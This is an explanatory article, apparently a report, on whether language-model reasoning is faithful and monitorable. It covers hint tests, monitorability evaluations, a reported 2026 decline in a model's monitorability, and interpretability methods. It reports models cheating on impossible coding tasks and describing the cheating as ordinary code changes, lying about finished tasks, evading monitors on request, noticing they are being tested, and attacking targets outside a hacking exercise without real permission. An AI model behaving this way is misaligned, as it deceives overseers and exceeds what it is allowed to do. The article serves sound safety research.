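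They treat these rates as a lower bound. If the answer stays the same after unlearning, the reasoning may be unfaithful, but the unlearning may also have failed, or the model may have had another way to reach the same answer. The test also works only when the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, which excludes cases where the written reasoning changed the answer.

Unlearning would have only a narrow use in auditing an agent. The figures in the invoice run came from a contract and a database, not from the model's weights, so there would be little to unlearn. An auditor could test a step that drew on general knowledge, such as how companies usually date their invoices, but would need access to the weights.

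The unlearning test also provides evidence that faithfulness and plausibility differ. People's ratings of how well individual steps supported the answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with the steps' measured effect on the answer. The correlation rose to 0.27 when Tutek and colleagues excluded steps whose removal had made the original answer more likely.

### Dependence between steps

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, examine whether each step depends on the earlier steps that appear to justify it. Suppose the agent writes the cap, the total, a comment on the supplier's reputation and then the difference of €12,400. The cap and the total are enough to justify the difference. If the comment also affects how likely the model is to write that figure, the model depends on something that is not part of the justification.

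Let A be a step, E all the steps before it, S the earlier steps that are enough to justify it, and q the question. The dependence then splits into two parts:

I(A; E | q) = I(A; S | q) + I(A; E without S | q, S)

I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing helps to predict another. The first part on the right is the dependence that the argument accounts for, and the second is extra dependence. The unfaithfulness score is the extra dependence as a share of the total over all steps and the answer.

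In mathematics and in questions that require combining several facts, Liu and colleagues found that models were less certain of an answer when it depended more on steps outside its stated support. Unfaithfulness was only weakly or inconsistently related to correctness, so an auditor cannot infer faithful reasoning from a record of correct answers. The measure would not detect the remark about overcharging, which is part of q, because the formula holds q fixed.

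### Deciding whether reasoning acknowledges a hint

The hint test requires a person, or usually an automated classifier, to decide whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. A search for 38 text patterns found acknowledgment in 74.4% of cases. When a panel of three language models also reviewed the cases where the search had found none, the rate rose to 82.6%. The third classifier, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer, and its rate was 69.7%.

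The difference was largest for hints that appeal to someone's opinion.

| Hint | Patterns plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| A supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata containing the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Improperly obtained information | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Grading information | 80.6% | 77.7% |

Much of the gap comes from the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it. If the agent wrote "the employee thinks the supplier overcharges, but I will go by the contract", the pattern search would count a mention, while a stricter judge could decide that the agent denied being influenced. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the patterns and panel found acknowledgment in 883 cases where Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and Claude Sonnet 4 found it in only two cases where they did not.

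The choice of classifier also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the patterns and panel and seventh with Claude Sonnet 4. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 94.8% by one method and 74.8% by the other. Chen and colleagues had reported 39%, but they used different prompts, another version of the model and another judge. Young concludes that researchers should report a range from several classifiers and should not compare single figures across studies.

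The judge may also be wrong. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, checked their judge, gpt-oss-20b, by hand. It agreed with them 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Agreement can be high despite such errors when most reasoning contains no mention.

These problems make the exact rates unreliable, but the basic finding still holds. Even with the most lenient method, Young found no acknowledgment of the hint in 17.4% of the cases where it had changed the answer.

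### Omission and unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava also object to the test itself. They argue that a written explanation has to compress a large computation, so an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false.

They ran the hint test on three small models and classed at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful in every setting. They then applied other tests to the same texts. When they replaced the reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in up to 60% in one. In the unlearning test, at least half of the Llama-3.2-3B texts they could evaluate contained a step that affected the answer. These results are compatible if the hint test measures whether the reasoning is complete and the other tests measure whether it affects the answer, since incomplete reasoning can still affect the answer.

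Zaman and Srivastava supported this with a test that separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. They measured the direct route by adding the hint to the question while keeping the reasoning the model had written without it. They measured the route through the text by removing the hint from the question while keeping the reasoning the model had written after seeing it. For the invoice question, this second measurement would mean deleting the remark about overcharging but keeping the argument the agent wrote in response. If the argument still makes "over the cap" more likely, the remark influences the answer through the argument, even though the argument doesn't mention it. With a professor's opinion as the hint, the effect through the text was statistically significant for all three models on all three sets of questions.

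They also argue that models often omit a hint for lack of space. To test this, they sampled the reasoning many times and estimated the chance that at least one of k samples would mention the hint. If c of n samples mention it, the chance is

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With a professor's opinion as the hint, the chance for gemma-3-4b reached almost 90% at 16 samples, although it stayed below 50% for the other two models. It hardly rose when the hint was in metadata or was a black square beside an option.

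This evidence is weaker. If 2 of 20 samples mention the hint, the chance of finding at least one mention is 10% when drawing one of those samples and 76% when drawing ten, although each sample is just as likely to omit the hint. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random variation would have produced similar growth for every kind of hint, but there would also be no growth for a kind of hint that the model never mentions. Lack of space is also a poor explanation for Chen and colleagues' results, because the reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer.

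The distinction matters less for auditing than for a theory of explanation. A bank cannot use incomplete reasoning to determine whether an applicant's nationality affected a refusal, even if the stated reason did cause the decision. The nationality could have shaped an argument about payment history that then led to the refusal, and the bank would still have broken its rule.

### Hints that need no reasoning

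Most hints in these tests are also very easy to use. A model told that a professor favours option A can use that hint without working anything out in writing. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025) tested whether models show more of their reasoning when they need it.

METR first corrected a flaw in Anthropic's original test. The test gave the model a hint with the right answer to a multiple-choice question it had previously got wrong, but a model can get such a question right on a second attempt without using the hint. When METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 questions twice with no hint, the model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. METR therefore switched to mathematics problems with whole-number answers that the models had failed in all ten attempts.

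METR then wrote 131 clues. Some contained the answer, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. METR measured how often three models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B) could solve each clue when told to answer immediately. The three clues it had copied from Anthropic's test were trivial for all three models.

METR judged the models' stated reasoning by two standards. The strict standard required the reasoning to acknowledge the clue, and models often failed it even when the clue was difficult. The relaxed standard required only that the reasoning show every major step in working out the clue. METR found only three runs that plausibly failed the relaxed standard, out of 21,272 with clues that the models could not solve without writing out their reasoning.

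The relaxed standard allows false statements about where the answer came from. In METR's example, a clue reads "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This reasoning would let an auditor check the arithmetic but would mislead them about its source.

The reasoning was still informative. A separate model given the problem, reasoning and answer but not the clue identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. But the prompts were artificial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR firmly told the models to use them. This may have led them to discuss the clues more.

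METR expects the reasoning to show complex behaviour but warns that it may not show simple behaviour, such as taking a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a CV. The reassuring result for difficult clues therefore does not extend to the applicant's nationality, which a model can use without writing anything down.

### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They require each stated reason to be sound and to affect the conclusion, and the reasons together to disclose everything relevant that caused it. Besides the hint tests, they cite cases in which models corrected errors without saying so, and others in which models made nonsensical leaps in competition mathematics and still reached the right answer. They worry that people already rely on chains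 of thought, and estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used them treated them as a way to interpret the model.

Barez and colleagues are closer to their critics, Zaman and Srivastava, than the papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that reasoning can be useful without matching the internal computation one to one, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all reasoning is faithful. Both recommend adding causal tests. They mainly disagree about what to assume when those tests are missing. Barez and colleagues would not treat the text as an explanation until someone has verified it, whereas Zaman and Srivastava would not call it unfaithful just because it omits a hint. An auditor who has to defend a finding has good reason to follow Barez and colleagues, since an unverified reason may be false even if nobody has shown that it is.

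More data of the same kind would not end the dispute, because researchers have no agreed record of the model's reasoning to compare with the text. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that without one they cannot know whether a chain of thought is faithful or how much weight each of their tests deserves. More fundamentally, Jacovi and Goldberg note that the field has no standard definition of a model's reasoning process or standard way to compare two such processes.

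Two programs could check the invoices in different ways. One adds up all 12 and subtracts the cap, while the other starts with the cap and subtracts the invoices one at a time. They give the same answer for every set of invoices, so comparing inputs and answers can't show which program uses which method. Evidence for the third claim, description, therefore has to come at least partly from inside the model, so some researchers study the activations directly.

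Any readable text must also leave out part of the computation. For example, a model with 50 layers and 5,000 activations per layer computes 250,000 numbers at each position, whereas a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries less than 17 bits of information. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that every explanation will differ from the model's reasoning on some inputs, so anyone who looks for counterexamples will find them. They propose measuring how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

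A summary could be faithful in this limited sense if it correctly indicated which changes would alter the answer. The agent's reasoning implies that a cap of €270,000 would reverse its conclusion and that removing the employee's remark would not. An auditor could make 100 such changes, run the agent several times on each and count how often the result matched what the reasoning implied. A match in 95 of them would be a measure of faithfulness for this model, task and set of changes. A factor the auditor didn't vary, such as the name of the employee who asked, could still have affected the answer.

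## Whether stated reasoning is informative enough to expose problems

An auditor doesn't need a faithful account of everything behind an agent's answer to tell when the agent is inventing figures. It is enough for the agent to be monitorable. AISI defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

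### How faithfulness and monitorability differ

Suppose the database fails in step 5 of the example run, and the agent writes, "The query returned nothing. I remember this supplier's invoices from last week, so I will report €262,400." The model has no memory of last week, so its account of where the figure came from is false. But a monitor, usually another language model, would still detect that the figure did not come from the database, which is reason enough to stop the answer.

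Reasoning can also be accurate but fail to reveal a problem. Suppose the contract search returns clause 7 together with an amendment that raises the cap to €270,000. The agent writes that clause 7 sets a cap of €250,000, that the invoices total €262,400 and that the difference is €12,400. All of this is true, and the agent did use these figures, but it never mentions the amendment that makes its conclusion wrong. A monitor could notice the omission only if it saw the search results as well as the reasoning.

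Monitorability also depends on the monitor's abilities. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that reasons faithfully in French. A monitor that does not understand French cannot monitor the agent, even though all the information is there.

### Why hard tasks may force a model to write its reasoning down

The main reason to expect stated reasoning to be informative is that models need to write it to solve hard problems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* bases this argument on the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models.

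A transformer processes each token through a fixed series of layers. In a model with 50 layers, the output of layer 10 at one token can feed into layer 11 at later tokens, but never into layer 10 or below. If each layer counts as one step, a calculation that stays inside the activations can have at most 50 sequential steps, however long the text is. To take more steps, the model has to write an intermediate result as a token, which then enters at the first layer. In *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) calls this limit the model's depth and compares the written reasoning to a scratchpad for a hard mathematics problem.

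The argument has four premises:

1. An agent needs long planning to cause serious harm.
2. Long planning takes more successive steps than the model's depth allows.
3. A transformer can get past this limit only by writing intermediate results down.
4. A monitor can understand what the model writes.

If all four hold, any plan for serious harm will leave readable evidence. Each of them can fail.

Premise 1 does not cover harm that takes little reasoning. In one of Guan and colleagues' tests, an agent's tools fail and it can lie about having finished the task. The monitor could not detect some of these lies from the agent's reasoning, probably because such a lie needs no planning.

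Premise 2 becomes weaker as models improve, because a more capable model may carry out reasoning in its activations that an earlier one had to write out. Premise 3 holds for the standard transformer, but not for a design that sends activations back through the same layers. Premise 4 could fail if training changes the language of the reasoning. For example, a penalty for long reasoning rewards compressed text, which may no longer be ordinary English.

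Even if all the premises hold, the argument covers only the reasoning steps that the model needs. In METR's experiments, models almost always wrote out the steps for solving difficult clues but often did not acknowledge using the clues. An agent planning to hide a supplier's overcharging might have to write down which invoices to omit, but not why.

### Three kinds of test

To measure monitorability, researchers need cases where they know what the agent did. Guan and colleagues built a suite of tests that create such cases in three ways. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that the suite has 13 evaluations across 24 environments.

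| Kind of test | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change one thing in the agent's input, such as adding a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case, and measure whether the answers change | Evidence that the change influenced the answer |
| Process | Set a problem for which experts know only a few methods of solution, and keep the correct answers | Evidence that the agent used one of those methods |
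| Outcome-property | Set a task whose result reveals what the agent did, such as an impossible coding task that it can pass only by cheating | Evidence of the cheating |

An intervention test resembles the hint tests described earlier, but it measures whether a monitor can detect the influence using any evidence it has. In a process test, the monitor might have to detect that the agent used time dilation to calculate a particle's speed. Such a test can go wrong if the agent finds a method that the experts missed.

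The score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of problem cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of other cases that it does not flag. Suppose the invoice agent invents the total in 100 of 1,000 runs. The monitor flags 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900. The true positive rate is 80/100, or 0.8, and the true negative rate is 855/900, or 0.95. The score is their product, 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.

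A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One that never flags anything scores 0, although it would be right in 90% of these runs. The score also does not depend on how common the problem is, so researchers can compare models that misbehave at different rates. If another agent invents the total in only 10 runs, and the monitor's two rates stay the same, the score is still 0.76.

Intervention tests need an adjustment because nobody can be sure which individual answers the intervention caused. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses among four options, picking each 25% of the time. Given a hint, the model follows it 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks the hinted option 85% of the time. From the rise of 60 percentage points, researchers can conclude only that the hint caused at least 0.60/0.85, or 71%, of the answers that matched it, although the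 true share is 0.80/0.85, or 94%.

Guan and colleagues give a monitor full marks for its true positive rate if it flags at least that minimum of 71%. This makes the test lenient, since a monitor could miss a quarter of the answers that the hint caused and still get full marks. Process tests have a different weakness. An agent may use the right method but make an arithmetic error, so a wrong answer is not a clear negative case. Guan and colleagues therefore set the true negative rate to 1 and score only the true positives.

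The score is also unreliable when a change hardly affects the answers, because chance then determines most of the result. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI released most of the data sets and a method that is less affected by such noise.

### Reading the reasoning compared with watching the actions

Guan and colleagues gave monitors three views of the same runs: only the chain of thought, only the actions (tool calls, their results and the final answer), or everything. The monitor was usually GPT-5 Thinking.

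Monitors given only the reasoning did much better on average than those given only the actions, and those given everything generally did best. This is plausible because an honest mistake and a deliberate one can look the same from outside. If the invoice agent's program adds up 11 amounts instead of 12, the log shows the same omission whether the agent miscopied the list or wrote in its reasoning, "I'll leave out the largest invoice so that the total stays under the cap."

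Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned at length could match the abilities of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but it used more computation overall. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax". The models compared differed about a hundredfold in the computation used for their initial training, but OpenAI trained each one only once, so some of the differences in results may be due to chance.

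However, monitors did poorly when a model shifted its judgement of a personal dispute to agree with the user, which is similar to the invoice agent being swayed by the remark about overcharging. In a few of OpenAI's own training runs, text in the agent's final response misled the monitor, so more evidence did not always help. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may be better at interpreting the reasoning of other OpenAI models. This may partly explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the least monitorable reasoning of the models tested.

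Guan and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, makes reasoning less informative. In training runs for o3 and an early version of GPT-5.1 Codex Max, average monitorability rose at first and then stayed roughly steady, apart from a considerable dip in the middle of the Codex run. They concluded that this training did not meaningfully reduce monitorability at the scale then in use, but warned that two runs provided little evidence and that results might differ in larger runs.

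### The decline in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a substantial decrease in monitorability. OpenAI had run the same suite, with some additions, on Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, this time using Sol as the monitor.

| What the monitor sees | Astra's monitorability compared with Sol's |
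|---|---|
| Reasoning | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is longer |
| Actions | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the gap in the first row arose because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, sometimes almost none, and often left out the evidence a monitor needed. Its wording also contributed to the gap. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its cheating as an ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more openly called it a way around the restriction. OpenAI does not think this was necessarily deliberate.

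Longer reasoning did not close the gap in every test. When a patient's own diagnosis was added to a medical case, it changed Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave reasons that looked independent of it. Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read the answers did better on this test. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed those citations.

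Two other changes may explain the decline or make it worse. One is that Astra can now do much more without reasoning in writing. OpenAI cites AISI tests suggesting that the time horizon without reasoning has grown about tenfold. A time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. A tenfold rise would take a model from, say, three-minute tasks to half-hour ones, without a written step for a monitor to read. OpenAI has no current plans to offer customers a version that does not reason, but a model with this ability may write less even when it is free to reason.

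Astra is also much better at controlling its reasoning on request. OpenAI tested this by telling models how to write their reasoning, for example by using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. This control is a warning sign because a model could in principle use it to mislead a monitor. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to, but found no sign that it could conceal reasoning that a task required.

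The reasoning Astra writes down can still expose problems. AISI gave it simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It sometimes asked for permission, received only automated messages and went ahead anyway. An auditor who saw only the messages and actions might think Astra had mistaken the automated messages for approval, but in some cases its raw reasoning showed that it had recognised them as automated.

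Reasoning can also expose a weakness in the test. The evaluation company Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Apollo therefore did not treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment. Apollo could not compare Sol in this way because it had no access to Sol's reasoning.

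OpenAI still considered Astra safe to release, mainly because it judged the model better aligned. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But if those flags relied partly on the model's reasoning, less informative reasoning could explain some of the drop. OpenAI cautions readers to consider the limits of its monitoring when interpreting its alignment results.

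### Evidence that the decline will continue

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined which parts of a model's development contribute to the decline. It used two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without written reasoning, and how controllable its reasoning is.

| Part of development | Effect that OpenAI found |
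|---|---|
| Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text | Better prediction improves reasoning without written steps |
| Architecture | Some changes improve reasoning without written steps |
| Reinforcement learning | Can make reasoning more controllable |
| Training on text that models generated | Can make reasoning more controllable |

OpenAI measured prediction by perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning, and asks all leading developers to publish both figures.

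This counts against premise 2 of the necessity argument. Improving text prediction is one of the main ways developers make models more capable, so fewer tasks are likely to require written reasoning. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Both measures are imperfect, however, because a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may write it anyway, and a model that can control its reasoning may not tend to do so unprompted.

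AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own pre-release tests of leading models. On 2 December 2026, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. When reasoning becomes less informative, a monitor has to rely more on the agent's actions.

### The dispute over Astra

Two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. Press reports identified the technique as recurrent depth, in which a model passes its activations through the same group of layers several times before producing a token. This would let the model take more steps in sequence without writing them down, contrary to premise 3. OpenAI's published account of Astra's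 monitorability does not confirm that Astra uses recurrent depth.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) describes wider concern that Astra is a step towards models with opaque reasoning.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on 2 September that OpenAI's most advanced models, including Astra, were less than twice as deep as GPT-4, according to the translation in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026). He feared that confused reporting would set off a race towards models that nobody could monitor. He agreed that monitoring of reasoning was fragile and getting worse, but attributed this to causes other than architecture.

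Both sides therefore accept that monitorability is declining and disagree mainly about the cause. If Pachocki's figure is right, the limit on silent reasoning has risen but still exists. A model with twice the depth may be able to do more than twice as much, so the effect of depth could still be large. But AISI's estimate of a tenfold rise in the time horizon suggests that something besides depth contributed.

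OpenAI's system card supports Pachocki only in part. In it, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater controllability, but it does not give the same assurance about what Astra can do without reasoning. The November study found that some architectural changes do improve what models can do without reasoning. That makes the critics' general concern more credible, although it does not show how OpenAI built Astra.

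If an unusual architecture was the main cause, developers could agree to avoid it, but if the main cause was better text prediction, the problem will return with every stronger model, whatever its architecture. A few days later, Pachocki called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (2026).

Outsiders can hardly settle such questions unless developers report their measurements. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which Pachocki co-wrote, asked developers to do so in 2025. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), under the EU's code of practice developers file these measurements with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The code is voluntary, and signing it helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Filing the results with a regulator does not by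 itself make them available to customers or outside auditors.

### Keeping training pressure off the reasoning

The most established precaution is not to reward or punish a model for what its reasoning contains. If training penalises reasoning that mentions cheating, the model may stop cheating or may learn to cheat without mentioning it. In either case, the reasoning would contain fewer warning signs for a monitor to detect.

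Guan and colleagues tested the effect by adding such pressure when training models the size of o4-mini. General pressure against informative reasoning sharply reduced monitorability, mostly by making the reasoning much shorter. Pressure against mentioning three topics reduced it in only one of the 13 evaluations, perhaps because those topics seldom came up in training. A developer who accidentally applied such pressure could therefore miss the damage if they ran only a narrow set of tests.

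OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, yet the reasoning became less informative and more controllable. This suggests that avoiding direct pressure is not enough. Indirect pressure is harder to exclude. Training that rewards a certain kind of final answer can also change the reasoning before it, and limits on length encourage the model to leave things out.

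Developers could also have models reason for longer, or use a smaller model that needs more reasoning. Either would require more computation, and Astra's results on the medical test show that longer reasoning does not always help.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker, Anwar and their colleagues (2026) take a more active approach by adding a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They quantify this with mutual information, the measure of dependence introduced earlier.

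Suppose an observer who hasn't seen the reasoning thinks the invoice agent is equally likely to answer "over the cap" or "within the cap", which is one bit of uncertainty. If reading the reasoning lets the observer predict the answer with 95% confidence, about 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning has supplied about 0.71 bits of information. If the observer stayed at 50%, the reasoning would have supplied none.

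The reward requires neither a monitor nor examples labelled as good or bad. This avoids training the model against a monitor, which could teach it to write whatever satisfies that monitor. The researchers first tested the method on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less monitorable by compressing it, training against a monitor or training on artificial documents. The method improved monitorability in all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the reasoning more relevant to the answer.

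These results suggest that developers can reverse some of the damage. But reasoning can predict an answer without revealing what influenced it. For example, the statement "I will count the December invoice because it is dated 2025" predicts the answer "over the cap" almost perfectly, even if the employee's remark about overcharging was the real influence. The method is therefore better at exposing what an agent is about to do than at uncovering a hidden reason for it.

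### Asking models to report their own faults

A monitor can also use the reasoning an agent writes when questioned about a finished run. OpenAI kept the original question, reasoning and answer in the model's input, added a follow-up question such as "Did you do something sketchy?", and gave the monitor the model's new reasoning. This generally improved monitorability across four models, especially when they had reasoned little the first time, and asking repeatedly improved it further.

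The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the question and not its reasoning. Customers of hosted models usually cannot see the reasoning either. Such questions can also lead models to make false admissions, as happened when researchers required them to report hints.

Developers can also train models to make such reports, known as confessions. After its answer, the model writes a separate account of any instructions it broke or shortcuts it took. Training rewards this account only for honesty, so admitting a fault does not lower the reward for the task. In December 2025, OpenAI was still comparing confessions with follow-up questions, which it called similar in spirit. OpenAI's Astra system card lists confessions among the methods that might supplement or replace monitoring reasoning.

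A confession is a declared record, and its value to an auditor depends on whether something else can confirm it. An auditor can use the harness's log to check the invoice agent's admission that it never ran the program, but not its admission that the employee's remark influenced it. A confession that reports no faults is even weaker evidence, because the agent may have failed to recognise a fault or left it out.

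## Checking stated reasoning against the model's internal activity

To confirm the invoice agent's admission about the employee's remark, an auditor needs evidence other than the agent's own account. The model's activations could provide it, but they are unlabelled numbers that nobody can read directly. Researchers have three main ways to compare them with the text: train a small classifier to read one fact from the activations, change the activations and see whether the answer changes, or trace which internal features led to an output.

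### Probes

A researcher could use a small classifier, known as a probe, to test whether the invoice agent's verdict, "exceeded", was readable before it did the sum:

1. Collect several hundred runs on similar questions, some ending in "exceeded" and others in "within the cap".
2. Save the activations from one layer at the same point in each run, such as just before the agent writes its program in step 6.
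3. Fit the probe to predict the final answer from these activations.
4. Test it on runs that played no part in the fitting.

In one simple design, the researcher averages the activations for each answer and takes the difference:

w = μ(exceeded) − μ(within)

The result, w, is a direction in the space of activations. The more closely a new run's activations point along w, the more strongly the probe predicts "exceeded". Probes are usually judged by their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "exceeded" run scores higher than a randomly chosen "within" run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

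If the AUC stayed near 0.5 until the program returned €262,400, the activations would match the text, in which the verdict follows from the sum. An AUC of 0.95 before step 6 would be a mismatch, but it might be harmless, because by then the model has the 12 invoices in its input and may have estimated the total. A high AUC before step 5, when the model has seen no invoices, would be more worrying. It could mean that the employee's remark had determined the verdict, but also that employees tend to complain about suppliers who really do overcharge.

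### Interventions

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. To find out whether the information affects the answer, a researcher can change the activations during a run:

x′ = x + αw

Here x is the original list of activations and α sets the strength of the push. A positive α pushes towards "exceeded" and a negative one towards "within". Because any large disturbance can disrupt a model's reasoning, the researcher repeats the test with random directions of the same length and compares how often the answer changes in each case.

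Suppose pushing the model's internal activity towards "within" just before step 6 changed the final answer, although the program still returned €262,400. The verdict would then have depended on something other than the sum, contrary to the stated reasoning. If the answer stayed the same, the sum probably decided it, but the push may have been too weak or in the wrong direction.

### Attribution graphs

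Probes and interventions test a guess that the researcher has already made. An attribution graph can suggest what to look for. *Circuit Tracing* introduces the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. Researchers train a replacement model that imitates part of the original. It uses features, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. The replacement for Haiku had 30 million of them.
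2. They run it on one prompt and add correction terms wherever it departs from the original.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the next token.
4. They remove the weak links and group features with related meanings.
5. They suppress a group in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

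In the arithmetic case, Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other determined that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got this answer, Haiku wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is a correct method but not the one it had used. Haiku gave this explanation after its answer, so the case does not show that reasoning written beforehand is equally unreliable. A similar mismatch in step 8 of the invoice run would hardly matter to an auditor, who can check that €262,400 minus €250,000 is €12,400 however the model subtracted.

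The hinted-answer case is more serious. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a calculation it could not do unaided, involving five times the cosine of a large number, and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, as though it had calculated this. The graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's 4 to a value that would give 4 when multiplied by five. A reader commenting on Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, compared this to how the model writes rhymes, choosing the last word of a line and then writing the line to lead up to it.

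In the harder version of the invoice question, a graph might similarly show a path from "this supplier overcharges us" to the decision to count the December invoice. If suppressing the features on that path reversed the decision, the auditor would have direct evidence of an influence that the stated reasoning left out. A graph without such a path would be weaker evidence that the remark had no effect, because graphs are incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their graphs also don't explain why the model attends to particular earlier words, so an auditor couldn't use them to find out why an agent relied on one clause in a long contract and ignored another. Each graph covers the choice of a single token, and an agent's run may contain many thousands.

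In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2026), Zhao and colleagues built a graph for each step of a model's reasoning and trained a classifier to predict from the graph's structure whether the step was correct. The structure helped predict correctness, and changing individual features corrected some faulty steps. But the signs of error differed between kinds of task, so a classifier trained on arithmetic might not work on contract clauses. Adding the invoice amounts again is a much simpler way to check the sum.

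### The decision to call a tool

Tool calls suit these methods because the harness records whether a call took place. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning switched off. They built 500 pairs of coding prompts that differed in one verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. They averaged the difference in activations at layer 24 over 300 pairs and tested the resulting vector on the other 200. Adding the vector made the model call a tool on every "discuss" prompt, and subtracting it stopped every call on the "write" prompts.

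The effect was weaker in long simulated customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools. There, subtracting the vector stopped 36.7% of calls, and adding it produced a call in 70% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions. The vector is therefore part of how the model decides, but other factors also affect the decision in realistic runs. The vector also concerns only whether the model calls a tool, so an auditor could not learn from it why the invoice agent chose that supplier and that year.

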